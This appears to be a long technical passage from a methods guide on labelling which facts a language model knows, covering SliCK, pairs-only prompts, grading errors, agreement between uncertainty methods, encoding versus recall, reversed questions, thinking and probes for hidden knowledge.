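Half-known exemplars scored highest on this measure for all three collections, with both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. But they beat random exemplars by at most 1.6 points, and neither known nor unknown exemplars consistently beat the other. Lee and colleagues also tested arithmetic and two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. In these tests, a mixture of three exemplars that the model got right and three that it got wrong again did best.

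None of these tests asked for a single fact, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling. They give no strong reason to select exemplars by difficulty, which would require labelling the exemplars before anything else. Random sets avoid this circularity, and P_Correct is defined as an average over them. A researcher who searches for the best exemplars will measure how well the model can do with help rather than how well it usually does.

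Exemplars that end in "I don't know" are useful for studying abstention, but they interfere with labelling because a refusal counts as a failure. The effect was small in a test by Yang and colleagues, who gave three reasoning models a prompt with two exemplars, and then a version that used an instruction and one exemplar to tell the model to admit ignorance. Abstention rose from 0.4% to 4.9% for Qwen3-8B and by less for the other two, and accuracy didn't fall for any model. The effect could be larger for a chat model that declines more readily.

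The question in an "I don't know" exemplar also matters, because if the model knows the answer, the exemplar may teach it to decline things it knows. Yang and colleagues asked where Meta has its headquarters, which many models can answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking which whole number an unspecified person privately chose yesterday. No model can know that, so the same exemplar works for all of them.

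### Showing only pairs of names and answers

Researchers also have to choose how to word a question. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, propose testing knowledge without a worded question, arguing that a template can give away part of the answer. In earlier work, "x is elected y" got better results than "x has the position of y", perhaps because "elected" rules out posts such as professor. Picking the best of many templates also risks fitting the prompt to the test.

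Their prompt contains only pairs that share a relation, followed by a new name. To test Einstein's year of birth, they would write "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let the model continue. The model has to infer both the question and the form of the answer from the pairs. They chose 50 pairs after testing how the number of pairs affected accuracy on the birth years of Nobel laureates. Models that scored higher needed fewer pairs.

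They score the result in two ways. In open generation, an answer counts as right if it appears within a fixed number of tokens after the prompt. In the multiple-choice version, they compute the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and to each of 99 wrong answers from the same relation. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The fact counts as known if the correct answer has the highest probability, so a random guess would succeed 1% of the time.

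The table compares the pairs with question templates on 12 relations. Each figure is the share of facts a model got right, averaged over four open models.

| Test | Pairs only | Templates written by people | Templates found automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open generation | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Choice among 100 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Most of this advantage may come from the 50 examples rather than from leaving out the words. For one relation, Wu and colleagues tested versions with template wording between the name and the answer in every pair. The plain version did about as well as the worded ones, and better for some models. Wording evidently matters little once a model has seen enough examples, but that isn't a reason to avoid it.

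Errors in the examples are a greater danger than unknown names. Replacing 40 entries in a list of 200 laureates and birth years with invented people barely changed the probabilities Mistral-7B assigned to the correct years of the others. Giving 40 real laureates wrong birth years instead lowered those probabilities sharply. Short lists are less robust to unknown names. Llama 2 7B gave the right birth year for one physicist after four correct pairs, but not after four pairs with unknown names. This fits with Lee and colleagues' weaker results for sets made up entirely of unknown examples.

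Since the same prompt works for any model that can continue a pattern, Wu and colleagues could compare 49 open models on 50 relations and 20,000 facts. Versions trained to follow instructions nearly always scored below their base models. Wu and colleagues conclude that this training reduces the knowledge that can be extracted. The lower scores could also mean that chat models are worse at continuing a bare list, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

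The method works well for comparing base models, but less well for predicting what a model will say when asked a question. Wu and colleagues point out that completing "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" shows that a model can match the pattern, but not that it connects the pattern with the word "capital". The multiple-choice version also needs the probabilities of whole answers, which many commercial services don't provide.

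### How grading errors affect the label

In SliCK's check, ten of the 100 answers that exact match had rejected were actually correct. With a sample that small, the true share of wrongly rejected answers could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Looser string matching has a similar error rate. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that checking whether the response contains the right answer agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA.

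A model isn't necessarily a better grader than string matching. Yang and colleagues tested string matching and GPT-3.5 on 100 answers, and each matched the human verdict 88% of the time. Newer graders seem to be more consistent. Calderon and colleagues had one grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and another based on GPT-5 mark 4,160 responses, and the two agreed on 98.2%, though graders that agree can both be wrong. Many of the disagreements were about how much leeway to allow, such as whether "approximately 160 million" is right when the reference answer is 159.2 million. A researcher should settle such cases in the grader's instructions.

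The kind of grading error matters more than the total number, and the threshold determines which kind does the most harm. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly, but the grader rejects 5% of its responses because of their wording. The question will almost certainly pass "at least once", but it will pass "all ten" only 60% of the time. Under "at least once", a single wrongly accepted answer makes an unknown question count as known, whereas "all ten" would require ten such errors, which is very unlikely. Strict grading therefore suits a low threshold and lenient grading a high one. A majority rule tolerates a few errors in either direction. None of these choices helps when the model repeats one phrase that the grader always misjudges, so it is worth reading the most common rejected answer to each question, or at least to a sample of questions.

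Calderon and colleagues exclude responses from the score if they are only partly right or a grader can't assess them. In their example, a question gets three right responses, one wrong one, two partly right ones and two that can't be graded, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75, which is above their threshold. If all eight responses counted, the score would be 0.375 and the question would fail. The excluded responses made up less than 5% of the total, but they were concentrated in weak models. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, dropping a fact only when both questions of a pair were ungradable removed 10% of the facts, while dropping every fact with even one ungradable question would have removed 46%.

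### Settings by purpose

These settings are reasonable starting points for the most common uses.

| Purpose | Prompts and answers | Rule | Exemplars | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find facts the model probably lacks | At least 10 exemplar sets, with one greedy answer and several samples from each | Unknown if no answer is right | Random sets from the same relation | Exact match against a full list of accepted names |
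| Choose questions a model should learn to answer or decline | At least 10 exemplar sets, with one answer from each | Known if at least 70% are right, unknown if at most 30% are, and drop the rest | Random sets without "I don't know" | Exact match or a model grader, with a check of rejected answers |
| Estimate what share of facts a model can state | About 8 answers per question, spread over several prompts | Known if more than half are right | Random sets, or plain instructions for a chat model | A model grader, with a sample checked by hand |
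| Compare many open base models | One prompt of about 50 pairs for each relation | Known if the right answer is the most probable of 100 | Pairs with carefully checked answers | None, since the program compares probabilities |

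## Checking whether the labels are right

Nobody has a record of which facts a model's weights contain, so researchers can't look up whether a known/unknown label is right. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as a problem for every method of assessing a model's knowledge. But researchers can still test whether a label predicts the model's answers under different conditions. The model should keep answering known questions correctly and keep failing unknown ones.

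### What SliCK's categories predict

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-M, training it further on 6,142 questions and answers from the same 12 relations as the test questions. No subject or answer appeared in both sets, so the training couldn't supply the test answers. They trained five versions of the model, one on each of the four SliCK categories and one on the natural mix of all four. They stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data.

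Each version then answered 10,481 test questions, each preceded by an instruction instead of exemplars. The table shows the percentage each version got right, grouped by the category SliCK had assigned to the questions before fine-tuning.

| Questions used for training | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.5 |
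| MaybeKnown only | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.6 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 39.2 |
| Unknown only | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 37.5 |
| Natural mix | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 43.5 |

The four categories come out in the same order in every row, and the gaps between them are large. If the labels had carried no information, the version trained on the natural mix would have scored about 43.5% in each category. It actually got 98% of the HighlyKnown questions right, and only about 62 of the 3,462 Unknown ones. (Much longer training blurs the pattern, because it changes what the model can answer.)

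Accuracy also varies widely within the broad "Known" group. The version trained on the natural mix answered 64% of all Known questions correctly, but it got 98% of HighlyKnown, 68% of MaybeKnown and only 14% of WeaklyKnown questions right. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions is much closer to that on Unknown questions than to that on HighlyKnown ones, so a researcher who needs only two groups should think carefully about where to put them.

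### The comparison with P(True)

Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), a score from earlier work. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, such as "France" for where Paris is located, followed by the options (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "true". Its inventors applied it to the model's own answers, which makes it a test of self-knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues instead used the correct answer from the key, to test whether the model would rate it as true.

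They classified a question as unknown if its P(True) fell below a cutoff, and tried every possible cutoff. SliCK labelled about a third of the test questions Unknown. When the P(True) cutoff classified a similar share as unknown, the fine-tuned model answered many more of those questions correctly than it did of the questions SliCK had labelled Unknown. SliCK was therefore better at identifying questions the fine-tuned model would get wrong.

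Gekhman and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the comparison favours SliCK because the test, like SliCK, measures whether the model can produce an answer, whereas P(True) measures whether the model recognises one. The P(True) prompt also contained no worked examples, and a base model may handle such a prompt badly. P(True) could still be useful for a rough first sort of a very large collection, since it takes one short computation per question, while SliCK needs 170 answers.

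Even the main fine-tuning test is only partly independent of the original labeling. It removes the exemplars and changes the weights slightly, but keeps the same question template, answer key and exact-match grading. If the model always places Benedict in "Minnesota" instead of "Hubbard County", exact match rejects the answer both before and after fine-tuning, which seems to confirm the Unknown label. A fact that the model can state only when the question is worded differently would also fail both times.

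The low scores on Unknown questions therefore show that the labels are stable when one model is asked in one way. They are much weaker evidence that the facts are absent from the model's weights. This problem affects the HighlyKnown result less, because exact match doesn't accept wrong answers.

### Six other methods, compared with each other

A more demanding check is whether different methods give the same result. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of finding gaps in a model's knowledge.

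| Method | When the method counts a question as unknown |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The model gives its own answer a probability below a cutoff |
| Stated confidence | The model puts the chance that its answer is right below a cutoff |
| Hidden states | A small classifier, trained on the model's internal activations, predicts that the model doesn't know |
| Self-reflection | The model sees its own answer again and judges it false |
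| More information | The model replies that it needs more information |
| None of the above | The model chooses "None of the above", which the researchers add to the options |

The researchers tested Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and four Llama 3 models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. From each set, they used 1,000 questions to set the cutoffs and train the classifier, and another 1,000 for the test.

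They then made four changes that shouldn't affect what a model knows. They inserted extra spaces, shuffled the answer options, misspelled one word, or put one very easy worked example, such as "What is 2+2?", before the question. For each method, they compared the questions it counted as unknown before and after the change.

When few questions are labelled unknown, the share of verdicts that stay the same can make a method look more stable than it is. Suppose a method labels 60 of 1,000 questions unknown with the original prompt and 60 with the changed one, but only 24 questions are in both groups. The verdict is the same for 928 questions, or 93%. But of the 96 questions labelled unknown at least once, only 24, or 25%, were unknown both times. For the known verdicts, the overlap is 904 out of 976, or 93%. Zhao and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two overlaps as their main measure,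 which here is 2 × 0.25 × 0.93 / (0.25 + 0.93), or about 0.39. A score of 1 would mean that no verdict changed.

These invented numbers are close to the real ones for "None of the above" with Mistral-7B on MMLU. The table gives the main measure for all six methods with that model and collection.

| Method | Extra spaces | Shuffled options | Misspelling | One worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
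| Token probability | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Hidden states | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Self-reflection | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| More information | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| None of the above | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Across Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the scores for the first three changes ranged from 0.27 to 0.86. Putting the spaces and misspellings in different places hardly changed the scores, so unlucky random placement doesn't explain the low ones.

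The worked example had the most extreme effects. For "More information", the example ended by answering "No" to whether more information was needed. The models then almost stopped asking for more information, probably because they copied this pattern. This matters for labeling questions with few-shot prompts, because a single example changed which questions appeared to be unknown more than a misspelling did.

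Token probability scored 0.97 with the same example, but a method can be very consistent simply because it doesn't respond to changes that it should respond to. Among the questions that token probability counted as known both times, Mistral-7B gave the same answer only 68% of the time.

### Agreement between the methods

Zhao and colleagues report the share of questions on which two methods gave the same verdict. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, this ranged from 21% for hidden states and "None of the above" to 74% for "None of the above" and "More information". On HellaSwag, several pairs of methods agreed on only 7% of questions, even though the model, the questions and the prompt were the same.

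An agreement of 7% is far below the 50% expected from two coin tosses, so random error can't explain it. The methods differed greatly in how many questions they counted as unknown. If one method counts 95% of questions as unknown and another counts 4%, they can agree on at most 9%, even if they rank the questions identically by difficulty. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from where each method sets the cutoff between known and unknown, and less comes from which questions it ranks as harder for the model.

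High agreement can be misleading for the same reason. "None of the above" and "More information" agreed on 74% of the MMLU verdicts because both usually counted a question as known. They scored only 0.06 on the stricter measure, which also requires them to find the same unknown questions.

The cutoffs also caused some of the instability within methods. The automatic procedure for choosing them sometimes produced values as high as 0.98, which made nearly every question count as unknown, or as low as 0.01, which made nearly every question count as known. Zhao and colleagues replaced such values with 0.5. For stated confidence with Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, this raised the score after shuffling from 0.05 to 0.48, but many verdicts still depended on the order of the options.

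Larger models didn't reliably help. With extra spaces in the MMLU questions, stated confidence scored 0.84 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.58 for the 70-billion one. The usual summary scores wouldn't have revealed any of this. One common score combines the share of flagged gaps that are real with the share of real gaps the method flags. This score was 0.50 for self-reflection with Mistral-7B on MMLU, both for the original prompts and for those with spaces, shuffled options or misspellings, even though many individual verdicts had changed.

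None of the six methods produces known/unknown labels in the sense used here, because they judge each question without the answer key. The study also leaves out open questions, which have no options to shuffle. Its figures therefore can't serve as error rates for SliCK. They do show that whether a model is judged not to know something can depend heavily on the method and the particular prompt. In the example above, a developer might train a model to decline the 60 questions, when a few extra spaces in the prompt would have selected 36 other questions instead. A study that uses a single method should name it whenever it reports what a model knows, and should check whether its main result holds with a second method.

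### Does averaging over prompts solve the problem?

SliCK avoids some of these weaknesses by using ten exemplar sets and checking the answers against a key. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how stable such labels are. They took closed-book questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that a model had first answered wrongly, and re-asked them in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings. They separated the questions the model got right at least once from those it never got right, and split the second group by whether any of the model's responses expressed uncertainty.

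Labels from about ten paraphrases largely matched those from all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As Kim and colleagues added paraphrases, between 18% and 24% of the "never right" labels changed to "right at least once", and then the rate levelled off.

The labels were also more stable than the answers. Across decoding settings, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an identically worded response only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. An instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know" raised the "right at least once" group only from 62% to 64% of the questions. It mainly affected questions the model never got right, where it turned most of the confident errors into admissions of uncertainty.

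Averaging over prompts therefore helps, though a kappa of 0.8 probably overstates how much. The ten paraphrases came from the same pool of 30 that supplied the reference labels, so part of the agreement comes from this overlap. Ten paraphrases from outside that pool would be a fairer test.

If a question counts as known when the model answers it correctly at least once, adding prompts can only change labels from unknown to known. Kim and colleagues therefore advise treating the share of questions the model never answers correctly as an upper limit on the share it can't answer correctly with any prompt.

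Averaging only evens out the effects of what varies between prompts. SliCK varies the exemplars but uses one fixed wording for each relation, so its ten prompts can't show whether a different wording would work better. Varying the exemplars or the wording can't correct a mistake in the answer key, or a grader that always rejects "movie director". An audit has to change the answer key and the grader deliberately.

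### A practical audit

Auditing a random sample of 100 questions labeled known and 100 labeled unknown is enough to reveal serious problems. Running SliCK on them once requires generating 34,000 short answers.

1. Relabel the sample with fresh exemplars. Draw new sets that share no questions with the old ones, and keep everything else the same, including the number of answers and the threshold.
2. Relabel it with reworded questions. Put the exemplars into the new wording too, so that the prompt remains consistent. Faghih and colleagues offer a good model for this step. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then used two automatic checks to confirm that the meaning was the same. For a few templates, a person can do this by reading them.
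3. Grade the answers by hand. For each unknown question, read the most common rejected answers and look for correct ones. For each known question, read the accepted answers, especially if there are only one or two. Check the key itself against another source where an answer looks doubtful.
4. Report the share of labels that change at each step, separately for known and unknown questions.

Counting changes question by question is important because gains and losses can cancel out in the totals, as they did when Faghih and colleagues reworded their questions.

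Suppose SliCK's broad rule labels 700 of a developer's 1,000 questions as known and the other 300 as unknown. An audit of 100 questions from each group gives the following results, which are made up for illustration.

| Check | Changed among 100 unknown | Changed among 100 known | Estimated share of all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh exemplars | 12 | 5 | 7.1% |
| Reworded questions | 20 | 6 | 10.2% |
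| Hand grading | 8 | 1 | 3.1% |

The last column weights each group by its real size. For fresh exemplars, the calculation is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 5% = 7.1%. Dividing the total number of changes by 200 would give 8.5%, which is too high because the sample contains too many unknown questions.

The old and new labels therefore agree on 92.9% of questions. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions would agree on about 58%, so kappa is (0.929 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.83. The figures for each group are imprecise. For example, 12 labels changed in a sample of 100 unknown questions, so the true rate of changed labels in that group could be from about 7% to 20%.

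In this example, the known labels are mostly reliable, but many of the unknown ones are not. If 29 of the 100 unknown questions change label in at least one check, about 87 of the full 300 are doubtful. A developer who wants to train the model to decline these questions should run the first two checks on all 300, which takes another 102,000 answers, and correct the grading errors. They can then keep the unknown label only for questions the model never got right in any pass, and leave the others out of the refusal training.

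## Facts the model holds but the label calls unknown

A model can have a fact in its weights and still answer a question about it wrongly 170 times. SliCK would label that question Unknown, and an audit with new exemplars and wording might well confirm the label, because the prompts would all test recall in much the same way. A different kind of test is needed to find out whether the weights contain the fact.

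### Testing storage separately from recall

In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues published a test that separates "empty shelves" (facts a model never stored) from "lost keys" (facts it stored but can't recall). The test uses only the model's answers, so it also works for commercial models whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training data. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has six open questions.

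| Test | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, with a question about the bassist in place of the unfinished sentence | Bobby Paterson |
| Two direct questions | No passage. Each question names the band and asks for the bassist, once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language | Bobby Paterson |
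| Two reversed questions | No passage. Each question names Paterson and asks for the band, again in two wordings | Love and Money |

The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1. If g(q) is the share of gradable responses to question q that are right, then the model

- *encodes* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tests with the passage, and
- *knows* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it.

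Calderon and colleagues reason that one success in a context resembling the training text is enough to show that a model has encoded a fact, whereas a model that knows the fact should also answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. They always test encoding with thinking (step-by-step reasoning before the answer) turned off, because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

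The full set has 2,150 facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and automatic checks with a search engine removed those with more than one possible answer. The researchers then read 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and discarded 43 of them. Without this step, wrong answers caused by badly written questions could be mistaken for failures of recall.

### What the models stored and what they could recall

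Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, each with and without thinking, and sorted every fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Definition | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
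| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 25% to 33%, but its detailed results support the slightly higher figures.) In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32% because the larger model had encoded far more facts that it could fail to recall.

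Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because encoding requires passing only one of two tests, while knowing requires passing all of the other four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect should be smaller. Still, the 34% for GPT-5 doesn't mean that an ordinary question fails a third of the time. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it didn't reliably recall about 17% of them when the question ran in the same direction as the article.

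### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are much more common for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. For nine of the other 12 models, the gap between rare and popular facts was also larger in recall than in encoding, though the smaller Gemma models often hadn't encoded the rare facts. For a strong model, then, questions about little-known people and places are likely to produce many "unknown" labels for facts that the model has encoded.

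Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on the direction of the question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs it had got right and asked it to name the child from the parent. It succeeded on only 33% of these, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

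A few-shot label can therefore depend entirely on the direction of the question. Suppose a researcher tests the Tom Cruise fact with both methods and gets these hypothetical results.

| Test | Right answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SliCK: "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" | 10 of 10 greedy | HighlyKnown |
| SliCK: "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" | 0 of 10 greedy, 0 of 160 sampled | Unknown |
| An article on Cruise, cut off before his mother's name | 8 of 8 | Encoded |
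| Two direct questions without the article | 8 of 8 and 7 of 8 | Passes both |
| Two reversed questions without the article | 0 of 8 and 1 of 8 | Fails both, so the fact is not "known" |

In the second row, the exemplars would be other mothers and their sons. They show the model what kind of answer to give, but contain nothing about Mary Lee Pfeiffer that could help it recall her son. Drawing more exemplar sets wouldn't change that. SliCK has one question template per relation, which fixes the direction of the question, so all 170 answers test recall in the same direction.

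Rewording the question may not help much either. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between the two wordings and found no significant difference. They compared overall success rates, so they could have missed gains and losses on individual questions that cancelled out, like the ones Faghih and colleagues found. Reversing the direction of the question did visibly affect overall rates. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

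Researchers disagree about whether models fail reversed questions because they can't recall the answer. Calderon and colleagues think so, because the models no longer did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could choose from four options. Nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models could evidently recognize the right answer without being able to produce it.

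Controlled experiments by Berglund and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts that always appeared in one order, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When they described the work and asked who had directed it, the model was almost never right, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The model seems never to have formed the association from the work to its director.

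Both findings could be right, because the invented facts appeared in only one order, while the web probably contains many real facts in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models that saw both orders in training were almost equally accurate in both directions. But according to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), even models trained to answer both ways represent a fact and its reverse so differently that they seem to store them as two separate entries. A model could have one entry and lack the other, so a label should include the direction of the question.

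### How much thinking recovers

For models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known, and fewer than 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. With thinking, the gap between popular and rare facts shrank from 21 to 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from 9 to 2 points for GPT-5.

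In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations for why thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash answer questions that need no reasoning. One was that the model benefits from more computation. To test this, they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The filler carried no information, so some of the benefit of thinking must come from the extra computation. But filler never matched real thinking, and on SimpleQA Verified the benefit shrank when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

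The other explanation was that related facts help the model reach the one it needs. Without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the 10th king of Nepal. When allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and arrived at the correct answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the statement that contained the answer and put the rest of the list in the prompt, with thinking switched off. The model answered correctly again, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

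The model can also invent the related facts. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller difference when they compared different attempts at the same question.

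A label made with thinking off shouldn't be applied to the same model with thinking on. When Qwen3-32B had up to 100 attempts at each SimpleQA Verified question, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions it got right at least once. Failing with thinking on doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they don't use their best reasoning for recall by default.

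Further training can also make a fact easier to recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's occasional right answers trained it to recall those facts directly and reliably. The method only works if the model sometimes answers correctly, so it suits questions like those in SliCK's WeaklyKnown category better than those the model never gets right.

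### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Some stored facts may not appear in any reasonable number of attempts. In the 2025 study *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for them by scoring a list of possible answers instead of waiting for the model to produce the right one. For each question, they formed every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated

K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

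A K of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One example is the probability that the model generates the answer, and another is P(True), the probability that it judges a proposed answer to be correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the values computed inside the model as the model processes a question and an answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

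One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. These scores are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
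| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, and "Volvo Buses" didn't appear once in 1,000 samples. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and the probe nevertheless scored the right answer higher in all eight. Its highest score was only 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 applied to each answer separately would have rejected all six. A perfect K therefore shows that the answers are ranked correctly, but it doesn't show that the model has any confidence in the right ones.

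Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer from the key if it was missing. The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and question type. The relative difference averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B, so any allowance for hidden knowledge would have to be worked out for each model.

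For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 7.2% of questions on average, the model never produced a right answer and gave the answer in the key a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the right answer first. SliCK, which uses 170 answers, would almost certainly label such questions Unknown, even if it used several times as many.

P(True) was the best of the external scores throughout, which again suggests that models can recognize more answers than they can produce. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In 37.8% of the cases where a model failed to recall a fact, it still passed a recognition test, though some of those passes may have been lucky guesses. In the other 62.2% it failed both tests, so a single "unknown" label covers quite different cases.

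### Could the test be supplying the answer?

All these methods give the model or the researcher some help that an ordinary question doesn't. A probe is trained on examples of right and wrong answers, and a passage narrows what could come next. Either could make it look as if the model holds a fact when it doesn't.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on separate questions and removed overlaps with the test, so it couldn't memorize the test answers. They also trained it on one right and one wrong answer to each question, and used only questions that the model had already answered correctly. The probe therefore couldn't succeed just by telling easy questions from hard ones.

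These precautions don't stop a probe from relying on how the answers are written. The right answers in its training data exactly matched a database entry, while the wrong ones were random samples at a temperature of 2, which tend to be less tidy. A probe could learn to prefer neat, database-like names, and the right answers that the researchers added to the test also came from the database. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show that this is a real danger in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. When models generated their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer text matched or beat probes that read the models' internal states. The external scores in *Inside-Out* all came from the model's probabilities, so comparing the probe with them doesn't rule out that it relies on the form of the answers.

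Villuri and colleagues also argue that much apparently hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them correctly 89% of the time. The scores contained most of the information, but a strong bias toward "yes" hid it. Four worked examples removed the bias and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%.

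This second argument is weaker against *Inside-Out*, because a constant bias toward "yes" raises the scores of all the answers to a question equally and so doesn't change their order or K. But the prompt in *Inside-Out* had no exemplars, so the argument is still a reason to try a few with P(True) before concluding that only a probe can find the knowledge.

The passages used by Calderon and colleagues raise a similar problem. None contains the answer, and the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the context. The smallest Gemma model passed the test on only 14% of the facts with the same passages, so the context alone doesn't give most answers away. But a stronger model is better at guessing, and a passage about a Glasgow rock band formed in 1985 narrows down who its bassist could be. A good control would be to run the same test on facts that arose after the model's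 training ended, because any success would have to come from guessing.

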